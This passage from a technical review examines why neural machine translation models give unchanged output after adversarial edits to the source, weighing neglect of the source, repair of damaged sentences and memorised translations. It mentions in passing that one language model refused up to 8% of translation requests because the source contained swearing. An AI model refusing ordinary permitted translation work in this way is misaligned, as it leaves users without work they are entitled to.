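Many of the edited translation sources are gibberish, and researchers disagree about how a model should respond to such input. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) argue in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* that a reliable classifier should pick a label at random, with low confidence, when the input is meaningless. They sorted the words of one sentence in each pair alphabetically, and crowd workers judged the result meaningless in 94% of cases. A RoBERTa model still gave the same label as before sorting on 79% of pairs in MNLI, a dataset of the same kind as SNLI, with an average confidence of about 95%.

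Welbl and colleagues also think these models comprehend too little, but they are more cautious and say it is unclear how a model should behave on unnatural text. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Every training input has a correct answer, so the model has no chance to learn to be unsure. A model could understand real sentences well and still respond confidently to the input "did". *Out of Order* (2020) cites research in which people, too, kept the same interpretation when the word order changed, especially if one reading was much more plausible than the others.

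So the gibberish does little to support the view, and the well-formed questions support it only for reading comprehension. The closest equivalent in translation so far is K P's caption experiment, which used tiny models.

### Using part of the source

A model can use parts of its input badly without ignoring them. Replacing a question's subject hardly affected the VQA model's answers, but putting the empty phrase "in not a lot of words" before each question cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the model relied on generic words such as "what" and "many" and gave too little weight to nouns.

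Some of the neglect is due to the tests, which don't always require the whole input. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that a SQuAD model keeps 65% of its usual score with no question at all, so many of the questions can't have been needed to find the answers. The test also matters for recent language models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models and several older systems on inference problems with all the nouns removed. Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a set that people wrote to defeat such models. The pattern held regardless of model size, and the only exception was a model that reasoned before answering. If these systems did not use nouns, removing them should have lowered their performance as little on ANLI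 as on MNLI.

An unchanged output does not show that the model lacks the information. Language models trained on scrambled sentences had scored well, which led others to doubt that word order matters. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that these models still held information about the original order and that other tasks required it. In Jacobsen and colleagues' experiments, a second classifier that read only the discarded values $z_n$ identified the images better than the original classifier did.

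In translation, some of the attack's successes count against the strong conclusion that the model has not learned what the source means. One sentence in the supplementary material of *Ignorance is Bliss* begins "Well, I had a lot of time to think during those eight hours". The edited version includes "lots having moment fairly thinking inside these 8 hour", and the German translation stayed the same. We would not expect a model that had learned nothing about meaning to treat "time" and "moment", or "during" and "inside", as near equivalents.

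The claim that the models are "unable to capture the semantics" is therefore too strong. The evidence fits the weaker claim that they learn a lot about what words mean but do not reliably use every word that matters.

### Labels and sentences

Most of this supporting evidence comes from models that choose from a short list of labels. With three labels, a model that guesses at random gives the same label after an edit a third of the time. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found in *UnNatural Language Inference* that 98.7% of MNLI examples have at least one reordering of their words that still gets the correct label. But random guessing on ten reorderings would give the correct label at least once for 98.3% of examples, since $1 - (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.983$. The 79% agreement on alphabetically sorted sentences is better evidence because it has a clear baseline of 33%.

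An identical translation of a dozen words is more surprising than an identical label from a classifier, because it is unlikely to happen by chance. Systems that generate free-form text can also miss a change of meaning even when their output changes. Niu and Bansal compared chatbot replies before and after an edit, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. For one model, negating the messages gave 0.69, and harmlessly swapping neighbouring words gave 0.71. The replies changed by nearly the same amount in both cases, and their technical content did not reflect the negation. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) reports similar behaviour in six current models that write code, which often reused the old solution to a programming problem after an edit had changed the task. The models also passed the original tests 85% of the time with 90% of the problem statement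 removed, although a fragment may be enough to identify a well-known exercise.

The question-answering experiments also leave the paragraph or picture intact, and it often suggests the answer. A translation model has no second input. If its output stays the same after a source word is lost, it must be relying on the remaining source words, the replacements, or the target words it has already written. It also has to predict a whole sentence, which takes more than the few cues that can be enough to choose a single label. A system that ignored most of its source could not reach BLEU scores of 29 and 43 on unseen talks.

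The two kinds of failure also transfer differently between models. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. This suggests that both models had learned the same shortcuts from the data. The translation edits, however, seldom worked on another model, even one trained on the same talks. Welbl and colleagues' results fall in between. BERT failed on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa failed, but the edits found for RoBERTa worked on BERT only 17.5% of the time. The translation models may likewise be vulnerable on the same sentences but ignore different words in them. Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked all four models but did not report how much the vulnerable sentences overlapped.

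## The view that the model repairs a damaged sentence before translating it

On the repair view, a translation model treats a damaged source as if it were the nearest well-formed sentence, and translates that. An unchanged translation would then be a successful correction, even if it looks like neglect of the source. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes that people can similarly often understand a text even when the letters within its words are out of order.

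### Guessing the intended sentence

Suppose a system receives "Three later, Holmes was indicted" and translates it as if "months" were still there. The sentence obviously lacks a word, and the word has to be a unit of time, so most readers would mend it in much the same way. The noisy-channel model is a standard description of this kind of guess. Given a damaged sentence $s'$, the most likely intended sentence is

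$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} P(s)\,P(s' \mid s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that someone would write $s$, and $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ would turn into $s'$ by accident. Translation models do not compute these two quantities separately, but the formula gives a standard for judging their repairs.

Suppose "months" has a probability of 0.4 in this context, "years" 0.3, "weeks" 0.2 and "days" 0.1, and each is equally likely to go missing. The best repair is "months", which is wrong 60% of the time. The repair reliably restores the grammar, but the length of time is a guess, and someone who reads only the translation cannot tell that it was guessed.

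Tests for over-stability make such guesses look more accurate than they are, because they record only the guesses that leave the translation unchanged. A guess of "months" is recorded if the tester deleted "months", but not if the tester deleted "years", since the translation would then change. Gupta and colleagues found a case of this kind when testing commercial translators. They removed "European" from a sentence about "the European Union pledging countertariffs", and the Chinese translation still named the European Union. They counted this as an error, though a human translator might well have made the same guess.

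The factor $P(s' \mid s)$ also limits what counts as a sensible repair. In K P's caption experiment, "microscope" was changed to "bumper", but the French translation still contained the word for microscope. A man in a lab coat is more likely to look through a microscope, but hardly anyone who meant "microscope" would write "bumper" by accident, so a good repairer would leave that sentence alone. Repair is a more natural explanation when words are missing, misspelt or out of order than when unrelated words have replaced the original ones.

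### Sixteen ways to reorder a sentence

The repair view fits reordered sentences well because they still contain every original word. In *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021), Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues wrote 16 rules for rearranging English sentences. They gave the rearranged sentences to OPUS models, a widely used family of Transformers, to translate into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese.

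Four of the rules ignore grammar, eight move words of particular classes, such as nouns or verbs, and four rearrange the branches of the sentence's grammatical tree. Here are four of the 16 at work on "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live" (the software splits "couldn't" in two):

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap the verbs | Tom live he find n't said a decent place to could |
| Shuffle the last half | Tom said he could n't find a decent live place to |
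| Reverse the words | live to place decent a find n't could he said Tom |
| Mirror the grammatical tree | live to place a decent find he could n't said Tom |

Each translation gets two scores. Let $t$ be the normal human translation, $t'$ the same translation rearranged by the same rule, and $f(s')$ the system's output for the rearranged source. With BLEU as the measure of similarity,

$$\text{robustness} = \text{average of } \mathrm{BLEU}(t, f(s')), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{average of } \mathrm{BLEU}(t', f(s')).$$

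A system that repairs its source should score high on robustness, while one that translates the scrambled words in the order they appear should score high on faithfulness. On average, robustness was higher than faithfulness for all seven languages and all 16 rules.

The models recovered best from the rules based on word classes. Robustness exceeded faithfulness by the largest margin when the rule shuffled only function words, such as "to", "a" and "and". Full reversal and one of the tree rules gave the most faithful outputs, but robustness was still higher than faithfulness in both cases. Short sentences were easier to repair than long ones, and sentences that a model translated well in their normal order tended to score higher on robustness.

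Some repairs are impressive. Given "What this do you morning did?", the Italian model produced exactly the human translation of "What did you do this morning?"

Parthasarathi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the models correct sentences because they understand language, and suspect that correlations between short runs of words may be enough. A model trained on many sentences that contain "decent", "place" and "live" together could put those words in the usual order without identifying who is looking for a place.

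This casts doubt on understanding more than on repair, since estimating $P(s)$ requires knowing which sentences are common. But a model that relies on little besides that knowledge to repair sentences will also "correct" sentences that have nothing wrong with them. Parthasarathi and colleagues give the example of "the man bit the dog", which is unusual but clear. A system that translated it as "the dog bit the man" would be over-stable in the strict sense. Several of their rules, such as swapping nouns, can produce sentences like this, and an average over thousands of sentences does not separate them from the gibberish.

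### What the two scores measure

The low faithfulness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a scrambled reference is a poor model of a faithful translation. For example, the German for "I have seen the dog" is "Ich habe den Hund gesehen". Reversing the English gives "dog the seen have I", and a faithful, word-for-word translation of that is "Hund den gesehen habe ich". But reversing the German reference gives "gesehen Hund den habe ich", because German puts the participle at the end. The two contain the same five words but share no three-word sequence, so the faithful translation gets a BLEU score of zero for faithfulness.

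Random shuffles are worse still, because shuffling an English sentence and its German translation separately gives two unrelated orders, and no translator could work out one from the other. Much of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the models made no repairs.

The robustness score has a different problem. It compares the output with a human translation rather than with the model's output before the reordering, so it does not measure whether the output stayed the same. The model's translation of the Italian question scored 0 against the human one when the question was in its normal order, and 100 after it was shuffled. The translation must have changed, yet the robustness score is perfect. Parthasarathi and colleagues found such improvements only rarely, but a middling score is just as ambiguous, because it could come from an unchanged mediocre translation or from a new one.

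Bergmanis et al., in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, used a more direct measure. They made ten noisy versions of each sentence, with errors such as misspellings or wrong punctuation, and counted the edits needed to turn each version's translation into the clean sentence's translation. A score of 0 means that all ten translations match the clean sentence's translation.

Parthasarathi and colleagues also found that the models stayed robust only when the reordering left the source fairly close to the original. Some of their rules change very little. For example, swapping a noun and an adjective turns "We have a white cat" into "We have a cat white", which is still easy to read. The high average for such rules is weak evidence of how the models handle sentences in which everything has moved.

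A good output for a jumbled source may also have causes other than repair. Of the seven languages, Japanese showed the strongest tendency towards robustness. Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that the reordering may have changed the Japanese sentences less. Memorisation is another possible reason. All three of their Japanese examples are Bible verses, and in two of them the model's output for the jumbled verse matched the human translation exactly. If the model had seen these verses in training, it could have reproduced the translations after recognising a few words.

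### How much word order matters

A Transformer gets its information about word order from a list of numbers that it adds to each word's embedding. In simplified form,

$$v_j = x_j + p_j,$$

where $x_j$ stands for the $j$-th word and $p_j$ for its position. Moving a word changes only the second term. Everything that the embedding holds about the word itself still reaches the encoder, which may be why mild reordering does so little harm.

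In *Explicit Reordering for Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) rearranged every source sentence to follow the word order of its translation, so that for German "I have seen the dog" would become "I have the dog seen", and trained new models on the result. On English–German, Japanese–English and Chinese–English, these models scored up to 4 BLEU points higher than models trained on the normal order. They conclude that the Transformer is "very sensitive" to the order of its source. This seems to contradict the idea that models can recover from a wrong word order, but the study did not test already trained models on scrambled sentences.

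Part of that gain arose because Chen and colleagues also used the reference translations to rearrange the test sentences, so the order of each source revealed the order of the correct target. When their standard-sized models had to work out the new positions themselves, the better of two methods gained only 0.8 to 1.2 points. The experiment shows that translation is easier to learn when the source is in target order. Because it doesn't show what a model trained on normal English does with a jumbled sentence, it hardly conflicts with the findings of Parthasarathi and colleagues.

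Kocmi (2019), in *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, came closer to measuring how much a model can get from the words without their order. He trained an English–Czech Transformer on shuffled English sentences paired with the original Czech, so the model had no reason to rely on English word order. It scored 12.63 BLEU, against 23.48 for the same kind of model trained on normal sentences. A model can therefore rebuild a fair amount of a Czech sentence from unordered English words, but it loses a great deal. No repair can recover the intended sentence every time, because the words alone often fit more than one sentence.

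### Error detection and correction in the encoder

Parthasarathi and colleagues point out that a model could either restore the source and then translate it, or produce a normal target sentence without relying much on the source. Only the first is repair, and telling them apart requires looking inside the network, not just at its outputs.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, followed faulty words through the encoder layers of four kinds of Transformer. OPUS-MT models translate from one language into one other, while mBART, M2M100 and NLLB handle 50, 100 and over 200 languages respectively. They took sentences from European Parliament speeches and, where they could, put one error into each: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a singular noun in place of a plural (or the reverse).

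To test whether the encoder's vectors contain information about the error, they trained a separate probe for each encoder layer. A probe is a small classifier, here with a single layer of its own, that takes the vector for one word and predicts whether the word is grammatically correct. The translation model stays fixed, so if a probe succeeds, the information must already be in the vectors. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the probe misses errors or raises false alarms.

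Detection generally improved over the first half of the layers. For wrong articles, F1 was already about 0.7 at the first layer. For errors in noun number, it started near 0 in English and never exceeded 0.48, but it reached 0.84 in French. The difference makes sense because the words around an English noun often don't show whether it should be singular or plural, while French articles and adjectives do, so a noun with the wrong number doesn't agree with them.

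For the correction, Issam and colleagues compared the vectors of the faulty words, $\tilde{W}$, with the vectors that the correct words have in the clean sentences, $W$. Their distance is

$$D = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\tilde{W}, W).$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of vectors are by checking whether items close together in one set are also close together in the other. A perfect match has a CKA of 1 and a distance of 0. In the original models, the distance mostly shrank from layer to layer, but for prepositions it grew again in the deeper layers.

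Issam and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the encoder first detects the faulty word, then corrects it by moving its vector towards the correct form. In the original models, though, the shrinking distance has a simpler explanation, which they also mention. "A" and "the" do the same job in a sentence, and here they have the same neighbours, so their vectors will grow more alike as the encoder mixes in information from those neighbours, whether or not anything corrects the error. The probes also continued to detect the errors about as well in the deeper layers, so the vectors still contained information about the mistake.

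The best evidence for internal correction comes from models deliberately trained to make it, through extra training on faulty sentences paired with correct translations. Their distances fell almost to zero in most cases. Their probes did well in the early layers but worse in the later ones, as one would expect if the encoder had removed the error by then.

### Robustness heads

Issam and colleagues also looked for the parts of the encoder that do the correcting. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and each compute their own weighted mixture of the words in the sentence. By switching off one head $h$ at a time and measuring the distance in the next layer,

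$$D_h = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\tilde{W}_h, W),$$

they could see how much the head had been helping. Here $\tilde{W}_h$ holds the faulty words' vectors without that head. If the distance is normally 0.10 and rises to 0.25 when one head is off, that head was pulling the faulty words towards their correct forms. Issam and colleagues call such heads robustness heads.

These heads attended to words that could help a person fix the same mistake. For article errors in English, they attended mainly to adjectives, nouns and proper nouns. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which is often an adjective. In French, where most adjectives follow the noun, they attended mainly to nouns. For preposition errors, they attended to verbs, nouns and determiners.

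Training on faulty sentences hardly changed what the heads attended to. In one OPUS-MT model, for example, their average attention to proper nouns went from 0.057 to 0.061. But the encoder used them more. In the deeper layers of the retrained models, the robustness heads more often had the greatest influence on a faulty word. Issam and colleagues conclude that the extra training builds on a mechanism the original models already had. However, masking only shows a head's effect on a word's vector, and a change in that vector may not alter the translation.

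The translation scores, measured with COMET, fit their account. COMET is a neural measure of translation quality that agrees with human judgements better than BLEU does. For translation from English into Spanish, the table shows how many COMET points the models lose with one error per sentence, as a range over the three types of error. The models score between 75 and 80 on clean text.

| Model | Original | After training on clean speeches | After training on faulty speeches |
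|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.97–1.05 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.06–0.23 |
| M2M100 | 0.88–1.36 | 0.99–1.07 | 0.03–0.28 |
| mBART | 0.79–0.81 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.04–0.20 |
| NLLB | 0.66–0.83 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.01–0.29 |

Extra training on parliamentary speeches made little difference by itself. Training on faulty sentences made the models robust, and they still translated clean text about as well as models trained on clean speeches.

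Issam and colleagues kept the decoder fixed in these runs and trained only the encoder. In a separate comparison, this worked almost as well as training the whole model, while training only the decoder helped much less. This is the strongest evidence that the correction happens on the source side. If the decoder were just filling in what usually comes next, training it alone should have helped more.

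### From one wrong article to a scrambled sentence

A wrong article damages a sentence only slightly. It leaves the other words intact and usually keeps the meaning. The wrong word also belongs to the same small class as the right one. Chaturvedi and colleagues' search changed far more of each sentence, often putting in unrelated words.

Issam and colleagues ran a harder test with Morpheus, an attack that changes the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives wherever this lowers the BLEU score most, so a sentence can contain several errors. From English into Spanish, the original models' loss rose to between 3.4 and 4.25 COMET points. Extra training on such sentences reduced it to between 0.19 and 0.5. Repair can therefore handle more than one error, but the models did it well only after the extra training, and the attack left the stem of every word intact.

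*Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (Shi, Grissom and Trinh, 2022) reports that deleting a single character from the source sometimes caused a severe mistranslation in models that read Chinese and English character by character. Such cases are rare, but they show that models don't always repair a damaged sentence, even when the repair is easy.

The edited TED sentences from 2019 only partly fit the repair view. A reader could restore the garbled saying about the whole and its parts. But if the edited sentences were generally repairable, the other models should have repaired them too, and they mostly did not. Models could differ in what they can repair, and a search that tries thousands of words will find the damage that one particular model can undo. But undoing that damage is a much narrower ability than reading through mistakes as people do.

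Another difficulty for this view is that some edits remove the information needed to repair the sentence. In one of the French cases, an edit changed "They" to "Hudson", and the translation still began with "they". "Hudson" gives no clue that the original word was "They", and a sentence can begin with a name. Even if the model guessed the original subject from the remaining words, that guess would score poorly under the noisy-channel formula.

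### When a repair is wanted

Whether a repair is welcome depends on why someone wants the translation. A tourist who mistypes a question wants a translation without the mistake. Parthasarathi and colleagues say that language learners and readers of poetry need the irregularities kept, because learners could then see their mistakes in the translation, and odd word order in a poem may be deliberate. They argue that current systems push everything towards standard language, and that users should be able to choose whether this happens.

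Professional translators do not follow one rule either. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the translation instructions for four collections of social-media posts. RoCS-MT was translated from English into French, FooTweets (tweets about the 2014 football World Cup) from English into German, and MMTC and PFSMB from French into English. For each unusual feature, the translators could normalise it, copy it unchanged, or replace it with an equivalent in the target language, as when the French "mdr" becomes "lol".

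| Feature of the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | normalise | normalise | normalise | normalise |
| Stretched words ("gooooaaaal") | normalise | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |
| Abbreviations ("gonna") | normalise | normalise | normalise | equivalent |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | normalise | normalise | equivalent | equivalent |
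| Unusual punctuation | normalise | copy | copy | copy |

In all four collections, translators correct plain mistakes, so an unchanged output in these cases matches what human translators aim for. The collections differ on odd forms that the writer may have intended. "Nooooo" and "no" have the same dictionary meaning, but a translation that ignores the difference loses some of the tone. Translating both the same way would be acceptable under the RoCS-MT instructions but a fault under the other three.

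None of these rules covers a sentence that lacks a content word. Given "Three later, Holmes was indicted", a human translator could ask the author, leave a gap, or add a note. If a translation system outputs "three months later" without marking the addition, readers of the translation cannot tell that the source was missing a word. This hardly matters in a chat message, but the reader of a court record would need to know.

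### Language models as translators

Large language models now do much of this work, and they tend to repair damaged sentences by default. Nishimwe and colleagues tested three small ones, with and without written instructions on how to treat unusual text. Gemma-2-9B corrected grammar, spelling, abbreviations and capital letters without being asked. Adding the strongly normalising RoCS-MT instructions raised its COMET score on the RoCS-MT collection by only 0.21 points, because the model already did most of what they required.

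Unlike the older systems, such a model can in principle follow instructions about what to repair, but in practice this worked unevenly. Gemma usually scored best, or close to it, with the instructions that matched the collection, but it sometimes translated hashtags it should have copied. Tower-7B, a model built for translation, produced nearly the same text whatever the instructions were. Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 8% of requests, often because of swearing in the source.

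The repairs can also go wrong. A French post begins "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", where "stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please") and "qitte" stands for "quitte" ("leave"). Gemma dealt with the misspelt verb but rendered "stoplé" as "stopped", apparently because it looks like the English word. The instructions made no difference. A reader of the English would see an ordinary word and nothing to show that the source said "please".

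Larger amounts of noise do not necessarily make these models fail. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Peters and Martins in which GPT-3.5 was surprisingly resilient to artificial typos in 10 to 100% of the source's tokens. The paper's own experiments put errors in the instructions and left the source clean. These errors mostly made the six models worse at following the instructions; for example, the models added unwanted text or answered in the wrong language. The translation itself suffered less.

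None of these experiments gave a language model a source with its words in the wrong order. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling brought word-level accuracy close to zero in two multilingual models trained to fill in hidden words. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested large language models on fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order. The models often explained a scrambled expression correctly but failed to put it back in order. Translation depends more on the meaning of the source than on its exact wording, so a model like this might give the usual translation of a jumbled source without reconstructing the sentence.

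## The view that the decoder supplies expected or memorised sentences

On the decoder view, a translation can stay the same even if the model does not repair the edited source, because the target words already written largely determine the ones still to come. A stronger version holds that a few familiar source words are enough for the model to reproduce a whole translation memorised from the training data.

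### A word's probability with and without the source

A language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it, with no source to translate. A translation decoder does the same but adds evidence from the source. In simplified form,

$$P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x) \propto P(y_j \mid y_{<j}) \times s(y_j, x),$$

where $s$ is the support that the source $x$ gives to the word $y_j$. Suppose the source multiplies the weight of the word it supports by 1,000 and leaves all other words alone, and the model then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

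After "Meine Damen und" ("Ladies and"), a language model might give "Herren" ("gentlemen") a probability of 0.98 and "Ärzte" ("doctors") 0.0001. At a point in another sentence where more words are plausible, it might give "Fisch" ("fish") and "Wein" ("wine") 0.01 each. The table shows how an edit to the source affects "Herren" and "Fisch".

| Target word | Edit to the source | Without the source | With the original source | After the edit |
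|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Herren" | "gentlemen" to "doctors" | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Fisch" | "fish" to "wine" | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

After the first edit, "Ärzte" has a weight of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, which is far below the 0.98 of "Herren", so the translation stays the same. After the second, "Wein" has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is far above that of "Fisch", so the translation changes. The source has the same strength in both cases, a factor of 1,000. A decoder can therefore use the source everywhere and still produce an over-stable translation wherever the target context is strong enough.

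In *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021) define the Margin as a word's probability with the source minus its probability without it. In this example, the Margin is 0.02 for "Herren" and 0.90 for "Fisch". To estimate it for real sentences, they trained a Chinese–English Transformer alongside a language model that shared parts of its decoder. Over 100,000 training pairs, the average Margin was 0.33. It was negative for 12.45% of words, where the source made the human translator's word less likely.

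Bad training data explains some of the negative values. In one pair, the Chinese sentence is about twins with completely different characters, while the English is a question about how somebody's mother kept the peace between two very different men. More than half of the English words in that pair had a negative Margin. A small Margin can also be harmless, as when the grammar requires an article. But the ordinary model had evidently not been making full use of the source, because when Miao and colleagues trained the model to increase the Margin, the average rose to 0.44 and human raters found that the translations matched their sources better.

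The same comparison works for whole texts. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) defines cross-mutual information as

$$\mathrm{XMI} = H_{\mathrm{LM}}(T) - H_{\mathrm{MT}}(T \mid S),$$

where $H$ is the average loss on the target text $T$, first for a language model and then for a translation model that also has the source $S$. In the example above, the source saves about 6.5 bits on "Fisch" and 0.03 bits on "Herren".

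### How much of each prediction comes from the source

The Margin requires a second model. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) uses a single model and measures how much the source and the preceding target words each contribute to a prediction. Its method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the most probable next word and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the values that produced it, in proportion to how much each one raised the result. For example, if a value with a relevance of 0.6 received inputs of +3, +1 and −2, those inputs get 0.45, 0.15 and 0.

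The total stays constant from layer to layer. At step $t$ of the translation, the shares of all the source words and all the earlier target words therefore add up to one:

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1.$$

Voita and colleagues applied this to English–French Transformers and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. If a smaller share means that edits matter less, the end of a translation should be more stable than its beginning.

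They then gave the decoder the opening of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share fell steeply at every position, even when the opening was only one word long. Editing the source creates a similar mismatch, because the decoder has the start of an old translation that no longer fits the source. If the model reacts the same way, it will tend to continue the old translation.

They also found that the source's share was higher when the decoder continued the model's own translations than when it continued human ones, perhaps because the model's are simpler. An over-stable output is the model's own translation, so the decoder may rely on the source more than the experiment with unrelated openings suggests.

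Models trained on more data relied more on the source. The smallest training set in this comparison had a million sentence pairs, more than five times as many as Chaturvedi and colleagues had for either language, so their 2019 models may have relied unusually heavily on the target side.

The balance also depends on the training method. Voita and colleagues tried minimum risk training, which removes exposure bias by having the model learn from the quality of its own candidate translations. When given unrelated openings, this model had the highest source share of those they compared. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the share, while replacing source words lowered it. These results suggest that ordinary training makes a decoder rely too much on its earlier words.

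However, the shares do not show what would happen if the source changed. A source with a share of 0.2 can still affect which of two nearly tied words is chosen, while a share of 0.6 may make no difference if the word was certain anyway. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) describes a method closer to an actual edit, which adds random noise to the source embeddings and, separately, to those of the earlier target words, and records how much the output's probability varies in each case.

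### Sensitivity to individual source words

Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, measure how much the output depends on each source word. They built a translation app for people who cannot read the target language. It highlights the source words that the system has probably mistranslated, so that the user can rephrase them. The uncertainty of the source word $x_i$ is

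$$U(x_i) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial x_i^k} \right|,$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole translation and $x_i^k$ is the $k$-th number in the word's embedding. A large value means that a slight change to the embedding would strongly affect the translation's probability. Sible and Chiang interpret a small value as confidence.

This is almost the same quantity that Min-Grad uses to decide where to attack. Since the loss is $L = -\log P$,

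$$\nabla P = -P\,\nabla L,$$

and $P$ is the same for every position in the sentence. The two methods therefore rank the words in the same order, apart from a difference in how they add up the numbers in each gradient. The search tries first to replace the words that Sible and Chiang's app would mark as safest.

A small gradient is ambiguous, though. The model may not use the word, which is perhaps the case for "literally", since the German translation of the saying about the whole and its parts left it out. Or the word may be so clear that a slight change to it makes no difference, although a different word would change the output. In the earlier microscope and telescope example, the model that relied only on the instrument gave "microscope" a probability of 0.998. The slope of that probability with respect to the instrument cue is 0.015, yet replacing the instrument lowers the probability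 to 0.002.

The gradient detected mistranslated words better than two methods based on target-word probabilities, with a best F1 of 0.19 against 0.12 and 0.10. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the errors. All three scores are low, so the gradient is a rough guide at best. It also cannot show on its own that the decoder ignores a word, which requires replacing the word and examining the result.

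### Memorised translations

In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) tested whether a model can produce a full translation from only part of the source. They count a training pair as memorised if the model, using greedy search, reproduces the whole training translation exactly from the first 75% of the source or less. Their main model was a large English–German Transformer trained on 48.2 million pairs.

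In one memorised training pair, the source was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", but the German translation meant only "Why study in Peru?" The model gave the same German when "Spanish" was changed to "University", "Short" or "Summer". When "Why" was changed to "You", it translated the whole line, including "Spanish Courses". The model could therefore translate those words, but the familiar opening had led it to repeat the incomplete translation from its training data.

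To see how common this is, Raunak and Menezes replaced one source word at a time with others that BERT predicted as plausible in context. In the table below, "retained part" means the part of the source that was enough for the model to produce the memorised translation, and "ending" means the rest. The last three columns give the share of edited sources that still produced that translation.

| Times in training data | Pairs tested | Memorised | Same after edit to ending | Same after edit to retained part | Same after edit to first word |
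|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 174 (0.17%) | 43.2% | 17.6% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 317 (0.32%) | 62.8% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5,381 | 17 (0.32%) | 49.5% | 28.4% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 1,885 | 5 (0.26%) | 34.0% | 27.4% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 976 | 7 (0.72%) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 11.4% |
| All | 208,242 | 520 (0.25%) | 51.7% | 16.7% | 8.0% |

Translations are stable under changes to the end of the source partly by definition, because a pair counted as memorised only if the model could produce the translation without the source's ending. Even so, a new word there changed the translation almost half the time. Changing the part of the source before the ending usually changed the translation, especially when the first word was changed. Memorisation therefore makes a model insensitive to some of the source but leaves it quite dependent on the rest.

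Raunak and Menezes report a correlation of 0.778 between the number of repetitions and the share of pairs memorised. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the calculation uses only the five percentages in the table, and the highest comes from seven memorised pairs. Without that group, the correlation falls to about 0.5. The comparison between one and two occurrences is much more reliable, since each group has 100,000 pairs. But in their two systems for Russian and English, pairs that occurred three to five times were memorised less often than pairs that occurred once.

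Memorised sentences also caused errors in commercial systems. In October 2022, Google Translate rendered both "ladies and CEOs" and "ladies and doctors" as "meine Damen und Herren" in a formal greeting to a president and a commissioner. Bing translated a sentence ending "our team is happy to be educated" as though the team were happy to help with further questions. Raunak and Menezes had found the original sentences with their own model and edited them by hand, so these cases show that the error occurs in other systems, but not that it is frequent.

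Their remedy exploits the weakness at the start of the sentence. They put an exclamation mark before the source, translated it, and removed the mark from the output. This produced a new translation for 339 of the 520 memorised sources (65.2%). For example, the new translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" restored "of Italy", which was missing from the memorised German. The exclamation mark worked best of the five symbols they tried. Further training on the new translations improved the model's output for these sources without lowering its general quality.

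*Finding Memo* looks for translations that a partial source can trigger. Memorisation can also be defined by how much a model's ability to produce a translation depends on having trained on that particular pair. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, measured this counterfactual memorisation with 40 models for each of five language pairs. Each model trained on a random half of the data, so about half the models had seen any given training pair. The score is the average probability per word from the models that had seen the pair, minus the average from the others.

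One English sentence mentions "our little adventure" in Alaska, but its Dutch translation omits the adventure. That translation got 0.80 with models trained on it and 0.22 with the rest, so its memorisation score, the difference between the two, is 0.58. A model has to memorise this omission because nothing else in the data would lead to it.

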